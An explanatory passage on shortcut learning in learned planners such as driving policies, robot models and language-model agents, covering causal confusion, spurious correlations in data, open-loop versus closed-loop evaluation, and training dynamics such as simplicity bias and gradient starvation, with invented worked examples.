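# Shortcut learning in learned planners: how irrelevant correlations in training data come to drive decisions

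## What a learned planner is and what counts as a shortcut

A learned planner is a trained system that chooses a course of action, such as a path for a car, a movement for a robot arm, a route through a graph or a sequence of calls to software tools. Its builders supply examples or a score instead of writing rules for choosing, and training adjusts a neural network until its choices match the examples or score well. Training data contain features that correlate with the right action but are irrelevant to it, and a network can fit the data by relying on them. Researchers call this shortcut learning, a term from the wider study of neural networks. The network performs well as long as the correlation holds. In a planner, errors can compound because each action affects the situation in which the system chooses next.

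### Four kinds of planner

Most learned planners are trained by imitation learning, reinforcement learning, or a mixture of the two. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the data are pairs of an observation and the action the expert took, and training minimises the average mismatch between that action and the network's output. The data don't identify which part of the observation the expert was responding to. Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

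Driving planners output a trajectory, a series of positions for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a planner by imitation to plan eight seconds ahead from a map, the traffic lights, the tracks of nearby vehicles and the car's own state. Other driving planners score a fixed list of candidate trajectories. In the notation of *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a scorer s gives each candidate τ a score s(τ, o) based on the observation o, and the car follows the highest-scoring candidate.

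Such a scorer may contain no prediction. *EditWM* (2026) and *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) add a world model, a network that forecasts how the scene will develop. Both run it forward under each candidate, and the scorer uses the resulting forecast to rate that candidate. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It uses future scenes as supervision during training, but when the planner makes a decision, the scorer reads from one shared memory and makes no separate forecast for each candidate. So a planner may compare trajectories without predicting what each would lead to.

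Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a short run of future actions Aₜ given the current observation oₜ. The observation consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints. Some of these models map observations directly to actions, while a growing number also predict future observations. *DexWorldModel* (2026) calls the conventional kind "fundamentally reactive systems". *LiLa-WAM* (2026) more cautiously leaves open whether foresight can emerge from demonstrations alone. Both papers propose models with explicit prediction, so a sharp contrast helps their case, and "reactive" describes a model's architecture, which does not settle what it computes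 internally. Model predictive control is the clearest case of evaluating futures. As *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) describes it, the controller runs a learned world model forward for several candidate action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can plan without having a planning module. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and stores its future moves internally.

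Language models write a route or a tool call one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the evidence on whether they plan ahead is mixed. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied path-finding among other tasks. How far ahead the models' internal computations reached depended on the task, and the models kept some information about correct continuations that they did not write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test: an internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and must also shape the words leading up to it. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continued with "an", partly because of internal features representing "accountant". Even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead when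 writing rhyming couplets. None of these experiments involves an agent choosing among tools, which might predict what each call would return or might go straight from the wording of a request to a tool's name.

All of these systems count as learned planners, whether or not they search through possible futures. Search does not rule out shortcuts, because the world model and the scorer are also trained networks and can rely on the same coincidences.

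### Causes, correlates and effects

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two networks with the same design learn to drive by copying a human. Network A receives an image of the windshield and dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but on the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on.

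Causal confusion is an imitator's mistake of treating a correlate or an effect of the expert's action as its cause. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian in the road, the pedestrian is the cause of the braking and the brake light is an effect. The light also correlates with the braking that follows, because a pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there. Other correlates are neither causes nor effects, such as a building that happens to stand beside a busy crossing.

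A planner that learns to brake only when the brake light is on can make few errors on its training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten stops, and at each stop the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the brake and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. The rule "brake exactly when the light is on" is then wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, or 98% agreement with the driver. But if the same rule controls the car, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start of the journey and comes on only after the car brakes.

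### A formal definition

Let u be the causal feature (the pedestrian), v the spurious feature (the light) and a the action. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, define the intended policy by the condition

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

Under the intended policy, v does not affect the probability of any action once u is given. A shortcut policy violates this condition. Tong and colleagues propose measuring the violation by the conditional mutual information I(a; v | u), which is how much information v adds about the chosen action when u is already known. It is zero for the intended policy. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) use the same division into task-relevant and task-irrelevant factors in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*.

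The measure can also be zero for a policy that depends only on v. If v never varies independently of u in the data used to compute it, v adds no information once u is known. The definition is therefore useful only on data where v sometimes varies independently of u, and one may have to create such data.

The do-operator, from causal inference, denotes setting a variable by hand. P(a | v) is an observed frequency. In the invented recording, the driver brakes in 190 of the 200 frames in which the light is on, or 95%, and in 10 of the 800 frames in which it is off. P(a | do(v)) is the frequency that results when somebody sets v. Suppose a mechanic wires the indicator to a separate switch and turns it on at arbitrary moments. The driver, who pays no attention to the light, still brakes in about 20% of the frames in which it is on, the same rate as in the whole recording. The two percentages differ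 because earlier events affect both the light and the present braking in the recording, while the mechanic's switch sets the light independently of those events.

Intervening on what the expert encounters shows which features are causal, and intervening on what the planner receives shows which features its decisions depend on. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) require that, for fixed u, the distribution of the planner's actions be the same under do(u, v) and do(u, v′) for all v and v′. Network A fails this requirement if someone turns the light off while a pedestrian is in view. Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that a network that outputs the same action in every situation meets it, so a planner can be free of shortcuts without being competent.

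Unlike the pedestrian and the light, some features are relevant to only part of a decision. A car's speed is relevant to how hard it should brake, but not to whether anyone is crossing. A planner can therefore use the same input properly for one part of its decision and as a shortcut for another, so a definition that assigns each feature to either u or v has to split that input in two.

### Present, encoded and decision-relevant

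A feature is decision-relevant if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the planner's decision. For example, Cheng and colleagues changed the steering angle in their planner's input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians during one left turn, and the planned path ran off the road. The steering angle was therefore decision-relevant in that situation. Every causal feature should be decision-relevant, so this is not a fault in itself. A shortcut exists when a spurious feature is decision-relevant.

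A camera image contains thousands of details, many of which have no influence on a planner's output. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) represents this with a causal graph in which one variable is part of the observation but has no arrow to the action. Finding a brake light in the training images therefore shows only that a shortcut is possible.

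A feature may also be encoded, meaning it can be read from the network's internal activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a concept from those activations. The network may still not use an encoded feature. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, though the task requires no planning.

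*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a language model can encode a coming rhyme at a line break without using it there. Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and had them write a second line to rhyme with it. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a run on a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, depending on the layer. The swap had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts and has a wide margin of error (48% to 78%), but the difference between Gemma and the other two models is clear.

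A probe may recover the state of the brake light from a driving network even if the light plays no part in the network's decision to brake. Finding out whether the light affects the decision requires changing the light, or the network's representation of it, and checking whether the decision changes.

### Why good test scores can hide a shortcut

Developers usually test a trained network on data held out from training. If the held-out frames come from the same drives as the training frames, the light and the braking are equally correlated in both, and the faulty rule again scores about 98%. A larger held-out set only makes this misleading estimate more precise. Tong and colleagues call a setting in-distribution if the correlation between u and v holds in it, and out-of-distribution if the correlation breaks. Randomly splitting one dataset therefore produces only in-distribution tests. The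 invented recording does contain a few frames that would expose the rule, those in which a stop begins or ends, but they barely affect an average over all frames. If the correlation were perfect, there would be no such frames. A policy with a shortcut can even score better on held-out data than one without, as happened in some of de Haan and colleagues' experiments.

A planner trained by imitation learns from situations that arose from the expert's actions, but in use its own actions determine which situations it meets. This causes a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, even on the same roads in the same weather.

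It therefore matters whether a test lets the planner act. Open-loop evaluation replays a recorded drive, asks the planner for a plan at each moment and measures how far that plan departs from what the expert did. The car never carries out the plan, and the next observation is the next frame of the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner acts, and its decisions change what it observes next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls this the more faithful measure of driving quality and notes that, for safety reasons, it is confined to simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) points out that in an open-loop test the recording fixes both the car's observations and the movements of everyone else on the road. A typical closed-loop simulator generates new observations and controls the other road users by algorithm. Some benchmarks, including DriveE2E, generate the observations but replay the other vehicles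 from recordings, so those vehicles do not react.

The brake-light rule does well in an open-loop test because the human in the recording keeps turning the light on at the right times, which nobody does in a closed loop. Cheng and colleagues measured a similar gap between open-loop and closed-loop results on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from real recordings. A planner given the car's past motion scored 90.28 in the open-loop test, against 81.13 for one given only the car's present position and heading. The order reversed in closed-loop simulation with replayed traffic, where the planner with past motion scored 61.02 and the other scored 85.99.

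Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between a planner's distance from the expert's path and its closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score.

A gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores does not by itself prove that a planner uses a shortcut. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe how a small departure from the expert's behaviour can take a planner into states that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors. This can happen even if the planner doesn't rely on any spurious feature. The gap also depends on how plans are scored. NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, rates plans for safety and progress rather than distance from the expert's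 path. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, its scores tracked the closed-loop ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although over only eight systems. SafeDrive still fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in the closed-loop ranking. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which the closed-loop benchmark penalizes.

A good closed-loop score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Letting the planner act breaks correlations that the expert's own behaviour maintained, as with the brake light, but not correlations that come from the setting. Suppose that in training a robot always sorted parcels in front of a blue wall and folded towels in front of a white one. If its testers use the same two walls for the same two tasks, a policy that chooses the task by the colour of the wall will pass.

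## How irrelevant correlations enter the training data and why training favours them

The parcel-sorting policy passes its test because whoever set up the workshop put each task in front of its own wall. This is one of several ways an irrelevant feature can come to accompany the right action. Causal graphs, which have an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, help distinguish these ways. Two variables can be correlated even if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other, for instance because they share a cause.

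### Where the correlations come from

The simplest pattern is a common cause:

spurious feature ← common cause → right action

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of language-model agents that store past experience in memory, gives an example from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. A task that involves heating something and putting it away makes "go to microwave" the right action, and also causes the memory system to retrieve earlier episodes that mention a microwave. The agent can then learn to go to the microwave whenever the retrieved text contains the word "microwave", whatever the task.

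In that example the data record the common cause. Often they do not. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses the case of a system that learns to price airline tickets from past sales. Holidays push up both prices and sales:

price ← holiday season → sales

Ticket prices and sales both rise in busy seasons. If the training data doesn't record the season, the system may learn that raising the price always sells more tickets. Here the spurious correlation is between an action and its outcome, so it misleads planners that learn from logged results. One remedy is an instrumental variable, which affects the action and influences the outcome only through that action. For example, fuel costs change ticket prices for reasons unrelated to demand, so the response of sales to those price changes shows the effect of price itself.

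The brake light belongs to a second pattern, in which the expert's past actions leave traces in later observations:

brake light now ← braking a moment ago ← pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian now → braking now

The light and the present braking also have a common cause. But here one path from that cause runs through the expert's own action, so the correlation breaks when the planner takes over.

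An action can also leave a less visible trace than a light. An imitator that receives several past observations instead of one can often infer the previous action from them. Successive expert actions are highly correlated, as *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) points out, so a standard imitator learns to repeat the previous one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In the invented recording, repeating what the driver did one frame ago is the same rule as braking when the light is on.

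Agents with a memory create this loop themselves, because they store their actions as entries and later retrieve them. *The Trap of Trajectory* compared agents with and without memory on ordinary tasks and on tasks built around spurious correlations. On ALFWorld, a memory system called AriGraph raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B on ordinary tasks from 51.9% to 86.2%. It also raised the rate of spurious reasoning from 10.6% to 52.7% where the common cause was recorded, and from 7.3% to 77.4% where it was hidden. The last pair of figures is less certain than the others, because the study infers a hidden cause whenever it finds neither a shared cause nor a path between a correlated pair in its logs.

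Data collection is a third source. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) separate correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds really do appear more often in front of water. A photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds tells us about the dataset and nothing about birds. Robot data have the same problem when, as in the example that Tong and colleagues give, one background texture always accompanies one object:

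background ← recording session → object → right movement

Recording many demonstrations in one scene is quicker than rearranging the scene each time, and large robot datasets combine many such single-scene collections.

Selection creates correlations by a different route. A variable with two causes is called a collider. Two independent causes can become correlated once someone looks only at cases in which the collider took a certain value. Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory records 400 attempts to pick something up. Half of the objects are heavy and need a full grip, while the other half are light and need a pinch. For each kind, half of the attempts take place under a bright lamp and half under a dim one. The operator drops every heavy object in dim light, and the laboratory discards failed attempts:

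right grip ← weight of object → recording kept ← lamp

Of the 300 remaining recordings, the 200 made under the bright lamp are split evenly between the two grips, and all 100 made under the dim lamp show a pinch. Dim light now always predicts a pinch, although the lamp had nothing to do with which object was on the table.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, describe a collider in the training method itself. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, and its output serves as the imitator's reward. Sometimes that network receives the state that follows an action but not the action. The next state depends on both the action and the source of the demonstration, so a reward based on that state alone can depend on who supplied the data. This is a practical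 concern because researchers often pool demonstrations from several sources.

Small datasets also contain coincidences that have no cause. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list this sampling noise alongside selection bias and the over-representation of some groups. An irrelevant detail that is equally likely to be present or absent matches a two-way choice in all of ten demonstrations with probability 1/1,024. If a camera image has 5,000 such details, about five of them will match by chance on average.

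The fourth source is the fixed layout of a training environment:

landmark ← designer's layout → position of the goal → right action

If the exit of a simulated maze is always in the upper right corner, "go to the exit" and "go up and to the right" often lead to the same moves. Similarly, if a coin always lies at the end of a game level, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" often lead to the same moves. Reinforcement learning is as vulnerable to this as imitation learning. The agent generates its own experience and may play millions of episodes, but the environment's design builds the same correlation into every one.

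### When the data cannot decide

Suppose the causal feature u and the spurious feature v are each +1 or −1, and the right action equals u. If v equals u in every training environment, the rules "follow u" and "follow v" both make no errors, and the same is true of any rule that adds the two features with positive weights and follows the sign of the sum. Collecting ten times as much data from the same environments would not distinguish these rules, because only a case in which u and v differ can do that.

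Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which means that every value of v has some chance of occurring with every value of u. Having several environments does not replace this condition, because methods such as invariant risk minimization, which look for a rule that works in all environments, need the correlation to differ between them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data. These predictors may still behave very differently in other settings, and the procedure has no way to choose the right one if it measures only held-out performance.

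D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by repeatedly training the same models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They changed only arbitrary details between runs, such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The copies scored almost the same on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which are inputs designed to reveal what a predictor relies on, and some had learned different shortcuts. A developer who trains one copy of a planner therefore learns little about what the next copy would do when the correlation no longer holds.

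Intervening is one way to choose between policies that explain the training data equally well. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes de Haan and colleagues' method for doing this. The imitator sees every input the expert used but does not know which ones mattered, so the method first trains policies for many possible causal graphs. It then uses targeted interventions to find the graph that fits. At the time of the survey, de Haan and colleagues had validated the method only in synthetic settings simpler than the driving problems that motivated it.

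An experimenter can usually choose the state in which a system starts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to decide which features to hide from the imitator. Their method doesn't require questioning the expert or specifying a causal graph in advance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influences the expert. They tested it on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a simulated arm.

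In the opposite case, the data do favour one rule, but the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. The doctors may have used information missing from the photograph, so the ink improves the diagnosis on the training data, and the best possible predictor for those data would use it.

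The same problem arises in planning whenever the expert has information that the recording lacks. For example, a parked van might hide a pedestrian from the camera but not from the driver. The brake light then gives an imitator information that is missing from the rest of the image. More data of this kind would strengthen the shortcut, and every retrained copy would probably learn it.

However, copies that fail in the same way do not prove a structural failure, because training tends to favour certain kinds of features over others that predict equally well. It can even favour them over features that predict better.

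### A worked example

Suppose that each right action y is +1 or −1. The causal feature always agrees with the action but has size 0.1, so it equals 0.1y. The spurious feature has size 1 and agrees with the action in 95% of cases. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the two products to get a score and chooses the action with the same sign as the score. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

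log(1 + exp(−y × score)).

The product y × score is called the margin. It is positive when the model chooses correctly, and it grows as the model becomes more confident.

In one gradient step, each case changes a weight in proportion to y times the feature, multiplied by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong action. With both weights at zero, that probability is one half. The average of y times the causal feature is 0.1. For the spurious feature it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. With a step size of 2, the weights become

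causal: 2 × ½ × 0.1 = 0.1

spurious: 2 × ½ × 0.90 = 0.9.

Multiplying each weight by the size of its feature gives that feature's contribution to the score. The spurious feature contributes 0.90, 90 times the causal feature's 0.01. Feature size affects both the weight learned in training and the result of applying that weight, so a tenfold difference in size becomes a hundredfold difference in influence. The shortcut's lower reliability reduces this only to ninetyfold.

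The model is now right about the 95% of cases in which the features agree and wrong about the rest. Without the spurious feature, the same step would have classified every case correctly.

Continuing with the same step size gives these approximate values:

| Steps | Causal contribution | Spurious contribution | Margin, 95% of cases | Margin, other 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.89 |
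| 50 | 0.12 | 2.85 | 2.97 | −2.73 |
| 1,200 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

For the first few dozen steps the shortcut grows quickly, and the model becomes more confidently wrong about the exceptional 5% of cases, which gives those cases more influence on training. At step 50 the model gives the wrong action a probability of about 0.05 in a typical case and about 0.94 in an exceptional one. Because typical cases are 19 times as common, the two groups now push the spurious weight equally hard in opposite directions, and it stops growing.

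Both groups still push the causal weight upwards, but their combined push is less than a fifth of what it was at the start, because the model already handles most cases well. The causal contribution therefore rises slowly and overtakes the shortcut's only after about 1,200 steps, when the causal weight has reached 18 and the spurious weight has fallen to 1.8. With further training, the causal contribution grows without limit, while the spurious one settles near 1.47, which is half the natural logarithm of 19 (the ratio of 95 to 5).

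So training on the 5% of examples where the two features disagree does eventually correct the model. But a developer who stops after 500 steps has a model that is 95% accurate on held-out data and wrong every time the features disagree. Many developers also penalise large weights, which makes a causal feature that needs a weight of 18 harder to learn.

### Availability and simplicity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, the two properties that compete in this example. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. In their two-class problems, it is the probability that the feature's sign matches the class. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input. They varied availability by amplifying a feature, as in the worked example, or by passing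 it through layers of a random network that the model must in effect undo.

Some reliance on a weaker feature can be correct, because two imperfect features together may predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier and called the excess reliance the shortcut bias. When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified by a factor of 64 but was only 85% predictive, networks still relied on it too much. The bias was larger in deeper networks.

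A similar effect appeared in images. ResNet-18, a standard vision network, classified pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour was a feature that helped predict the class. The network was biased toward the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. In a camera image from a robot or a car, the background usually covers far more pixels than the object that matters.

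Besides its size, a feature's simplicity also affects how easy it is to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A simple feature needs one piece, because positive values belong to one class and negative values to the other. In a complex feature, the classes alternate in bands, or "slabs", so the boundary needs several pieces.

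In one experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four vision networks learned to use only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random changed nothing. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from.

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the one most similar to the worked example, one simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while several complex features each allowed 100%. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100%. With the simple feature added, accuracy on new data fell to about 95%. Randomising the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, so the networks were using only that feature. A search over learning rates and other settings did not help. Shah and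 colleagues also tried ensembles and adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) on their datasets, and neither helped.

This work's weakness is that its definition of simplicity fits only datasets designed around it. It is hard to count the straight pieces needed to separate "pedestrian ahead" from "road clear" in a video. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the field's dependence on such semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. The paper defines simplicity bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

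### Starved gradients and large margins

The shrinking push on the causal weight in the worked example is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalises the idea. Once a network handles a case correctly using one feature, that case contributes little to the gradient, so the network receives too little signal to learn the other features in it.

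The formal version gives each feature a strength s and measures how much the trained network responds to it, z. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

The paper proves that this happens when two features are coupled, meaning they occur in the same examples, and feature 1 is the stronger. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks whose behaviour is close to linear in their weights. In a small experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common regularisation methods did not restore the curve.

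If the dominant feature remains reliable in use, starving the others protects the network against overfitting. For cases where it becomes unreliable, the paper proposes spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. In the mathematical model, this penalty removes the interaction through which one feature suppresses another.

Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" combines predictivity and availability, so the theory can't be used to tell which of the two made a feature dominant. The paper presenting the theory also attributes starvation to cross-entropy, the loss used in the worked example. Cross-entropy can't be essential to shortcut learning in general, because Shah and colleagues prove their main theorem for hinge loss. A case adds nothing to hinge loss once its margin exceeds 1, so this loss also cuts off the signal from cases that the network already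 handles well.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that when some linear rule classifies every training case correctly, logistic regression gradually approaches the maximum-margin rule as training continues. The maximum-margin rule is the one with the smallest weights that gives every case a margin of at least 1. In the worked example, it has a causal weight of 10 and a spurious weight of 0, so it does not use the shortcut.

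Puli and colleagues used almost the same set-up but added 298 inputs of pure noise. Their causal feature was always right, and their shortcut was ten times as large and right 90% of the time. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, the model classified all of them correctly. Its accuracy fell below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. The model had used the shortcut to classify most of the training examples and had memorised the exceptions by their noise.

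The worked example shows why memorising exceptions can require smaller weights than using the causal feature. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, 50 of them exceptions, and we add 2,000 noise inputs of about the same size as the causal feature. A rule that uses only the causal feature still needs a weight of 10, so its squared weights sum to 100. The model can instead give the shortcut a weight of 1 and spread small weights over the noise inputs to reverse the decision in the 50 exceptions, which brings the sum to about 21. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the shortcut rule is closer to the one that training approaches.

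Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin rule depends more on the shortcut than on the causal feature if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. To counter this, they propose losses that penalise margins that are too large as well as too small, which pushes all cases toward the same margin. In the worked example, the 95% and the 5% can have equal margins only if the spurious weight is zero. These losses reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks without labels for the shortcut.

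### Where the accounts conflict

Hermann and colleagues found linear models to be "relatively unbiased" and concluded that the bias comes from nonlinearity. They support this with a mathematical analysis of wide two-layer networks, where availability distorts the result for a common nonlinear design but not for a linear one. However, Puli and colleagues obtained a strong shortcut in a linear model.

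The difference probably lies in the data. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, even the better feature was only 90% predictive, and the inputs contained no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. In Puli and colleagues' data, the causal feature was perfectly predictive and the inputs contained plenty of noise. The worked example falls between the two. It is linear and noise-free, so the model eventually relies mainly on the causal feature, but only after a long period of relying mainly on the shortcut. Linearity therefore gives little protection against shortcuts if training stops early or the input has many irrelevant dimensions, as any camera image does.

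The two papers disagree more sharply about margins. Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to training's tendency to maximise the margin. In Shah and colleagues' data, a classifier with a large margin would have used the simple and the complex features together, but the networks relied on the simple one, which gave them a much smaller margin. The papers disagree partly because Puli and colleagues' theorem describes a linear model at the end of training, while Shah and colleagues' describes a network with a hidden layer after a small, fixed number of training steps. Margin maximisation cannot be the general cause of shortcuts if networks also take them when doing so reduces the margin. It looks more like one of several causes, and the best understood one for linear models.

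All of these studies trained classifiers, which assign one label to each input. A driving planner that scores a fixed list of trajectories can learn with the same losses, so the results apply to it fairly directly. But planners that output a path often minimise the squared distance to the expert's path. Repeating the worked example with half the squared error and a step size of 1 gives a similar result. Within a few steps the model relies mainly on the shortcut, and it needs about 340 steps to get the sign right in the exceptional 5%, even though the causal feature alone would allow zero error. The theory fits reinforcement learning less well because the agent's decisions change which examples it sees next.

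The few frames in a recorded drive where the brake-light rule fails include every decision to start or stop braking. These can be the most important frames in the drive, but the training average gives each one the same weight as any other frame.

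## Driving planners that copy their own past motion

Suppose a recording of a drive has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes on five occasions. An imitator that repeats whatever the driver did one frame earlier is wrong only in the ten frames where the driver presses or releases the brake, so it agrees with the driver in 99% of frames. Like the brake-light rule, it never brakes when it controls a car that starts with the brake released.

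Recording more frames per second makes the copying rule look better. At twice the frame rate, the same drive has 2,000 frames but still only ten moments when the driver presses or releases the brake, so the rule's agreement with the driver rises to 99.5%. An imitator that responds to the road but misjudges one frame in fifty scores 98%. A developer who chooses between the two by held-out error will therefore pick the copying rule, even though it cannot drive.

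An imitator that sees past frames can learn this rule, which is the copycat problem described earlier. Developers still have good reason to supply those frames, because a single image does not show how fast the vehicles ahead are travelling.

### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues measured the harm by taking five tasks that networks could already learn by imitation and adding the previous action to the input. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One network received the previous action as an extra number or as a small digit drawn on the screen. The other received random noise instead of the number, or the screen without the digit.

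All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Networks trained without the previous action as an input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but those given it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the digit had lower held-out error but also lower reward.

Statistics on the recorded data would not have revealed the problem. In MountainCar, the two features that determine the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it. The previous action, which is irrelevant, carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the two causes. Causal-discovery methods usually test whether a feature still carries information about the expert's action once the preceding state and action are known. By that test, all three features carried less than 0.03 bits, because the preceding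 state and action completely determine where the car is now. These methods would therefore detect no influence of the present state on the expert.

De Haan and colleagues added the digit to the screen themselves, so these experiments do not show how often the problem arises naturally. They address that question with results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images. Some networks also received the car's past positions.

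| | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary too much to prove much on their own, but the network with less information did better on all three driving measures. This is strong evidence that past positions can lower held-out error and make driving worse. De Haan and colleagues call it strong evidence of causal confusion, but nobody altered the past positions to see whether the network was copying them.

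### Searching for the right inputs

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find the features the expert responded to and hide the rest. It starts from a situation described by n separate features. A mask is a list of n ones and zeros that determines which features the policy can see, so there are 2ⁿ possible masks. Training a network for each would take far too long, and they train a single network for all of them:

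π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

Here X is the list of features, G is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its mask entry, which is one or zero. For every training example, the procedure draws a mask at random and sets the hidden features to zero. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. After training, the network contains a policy for every mask, each imitating the expert as well as its visible features allow.

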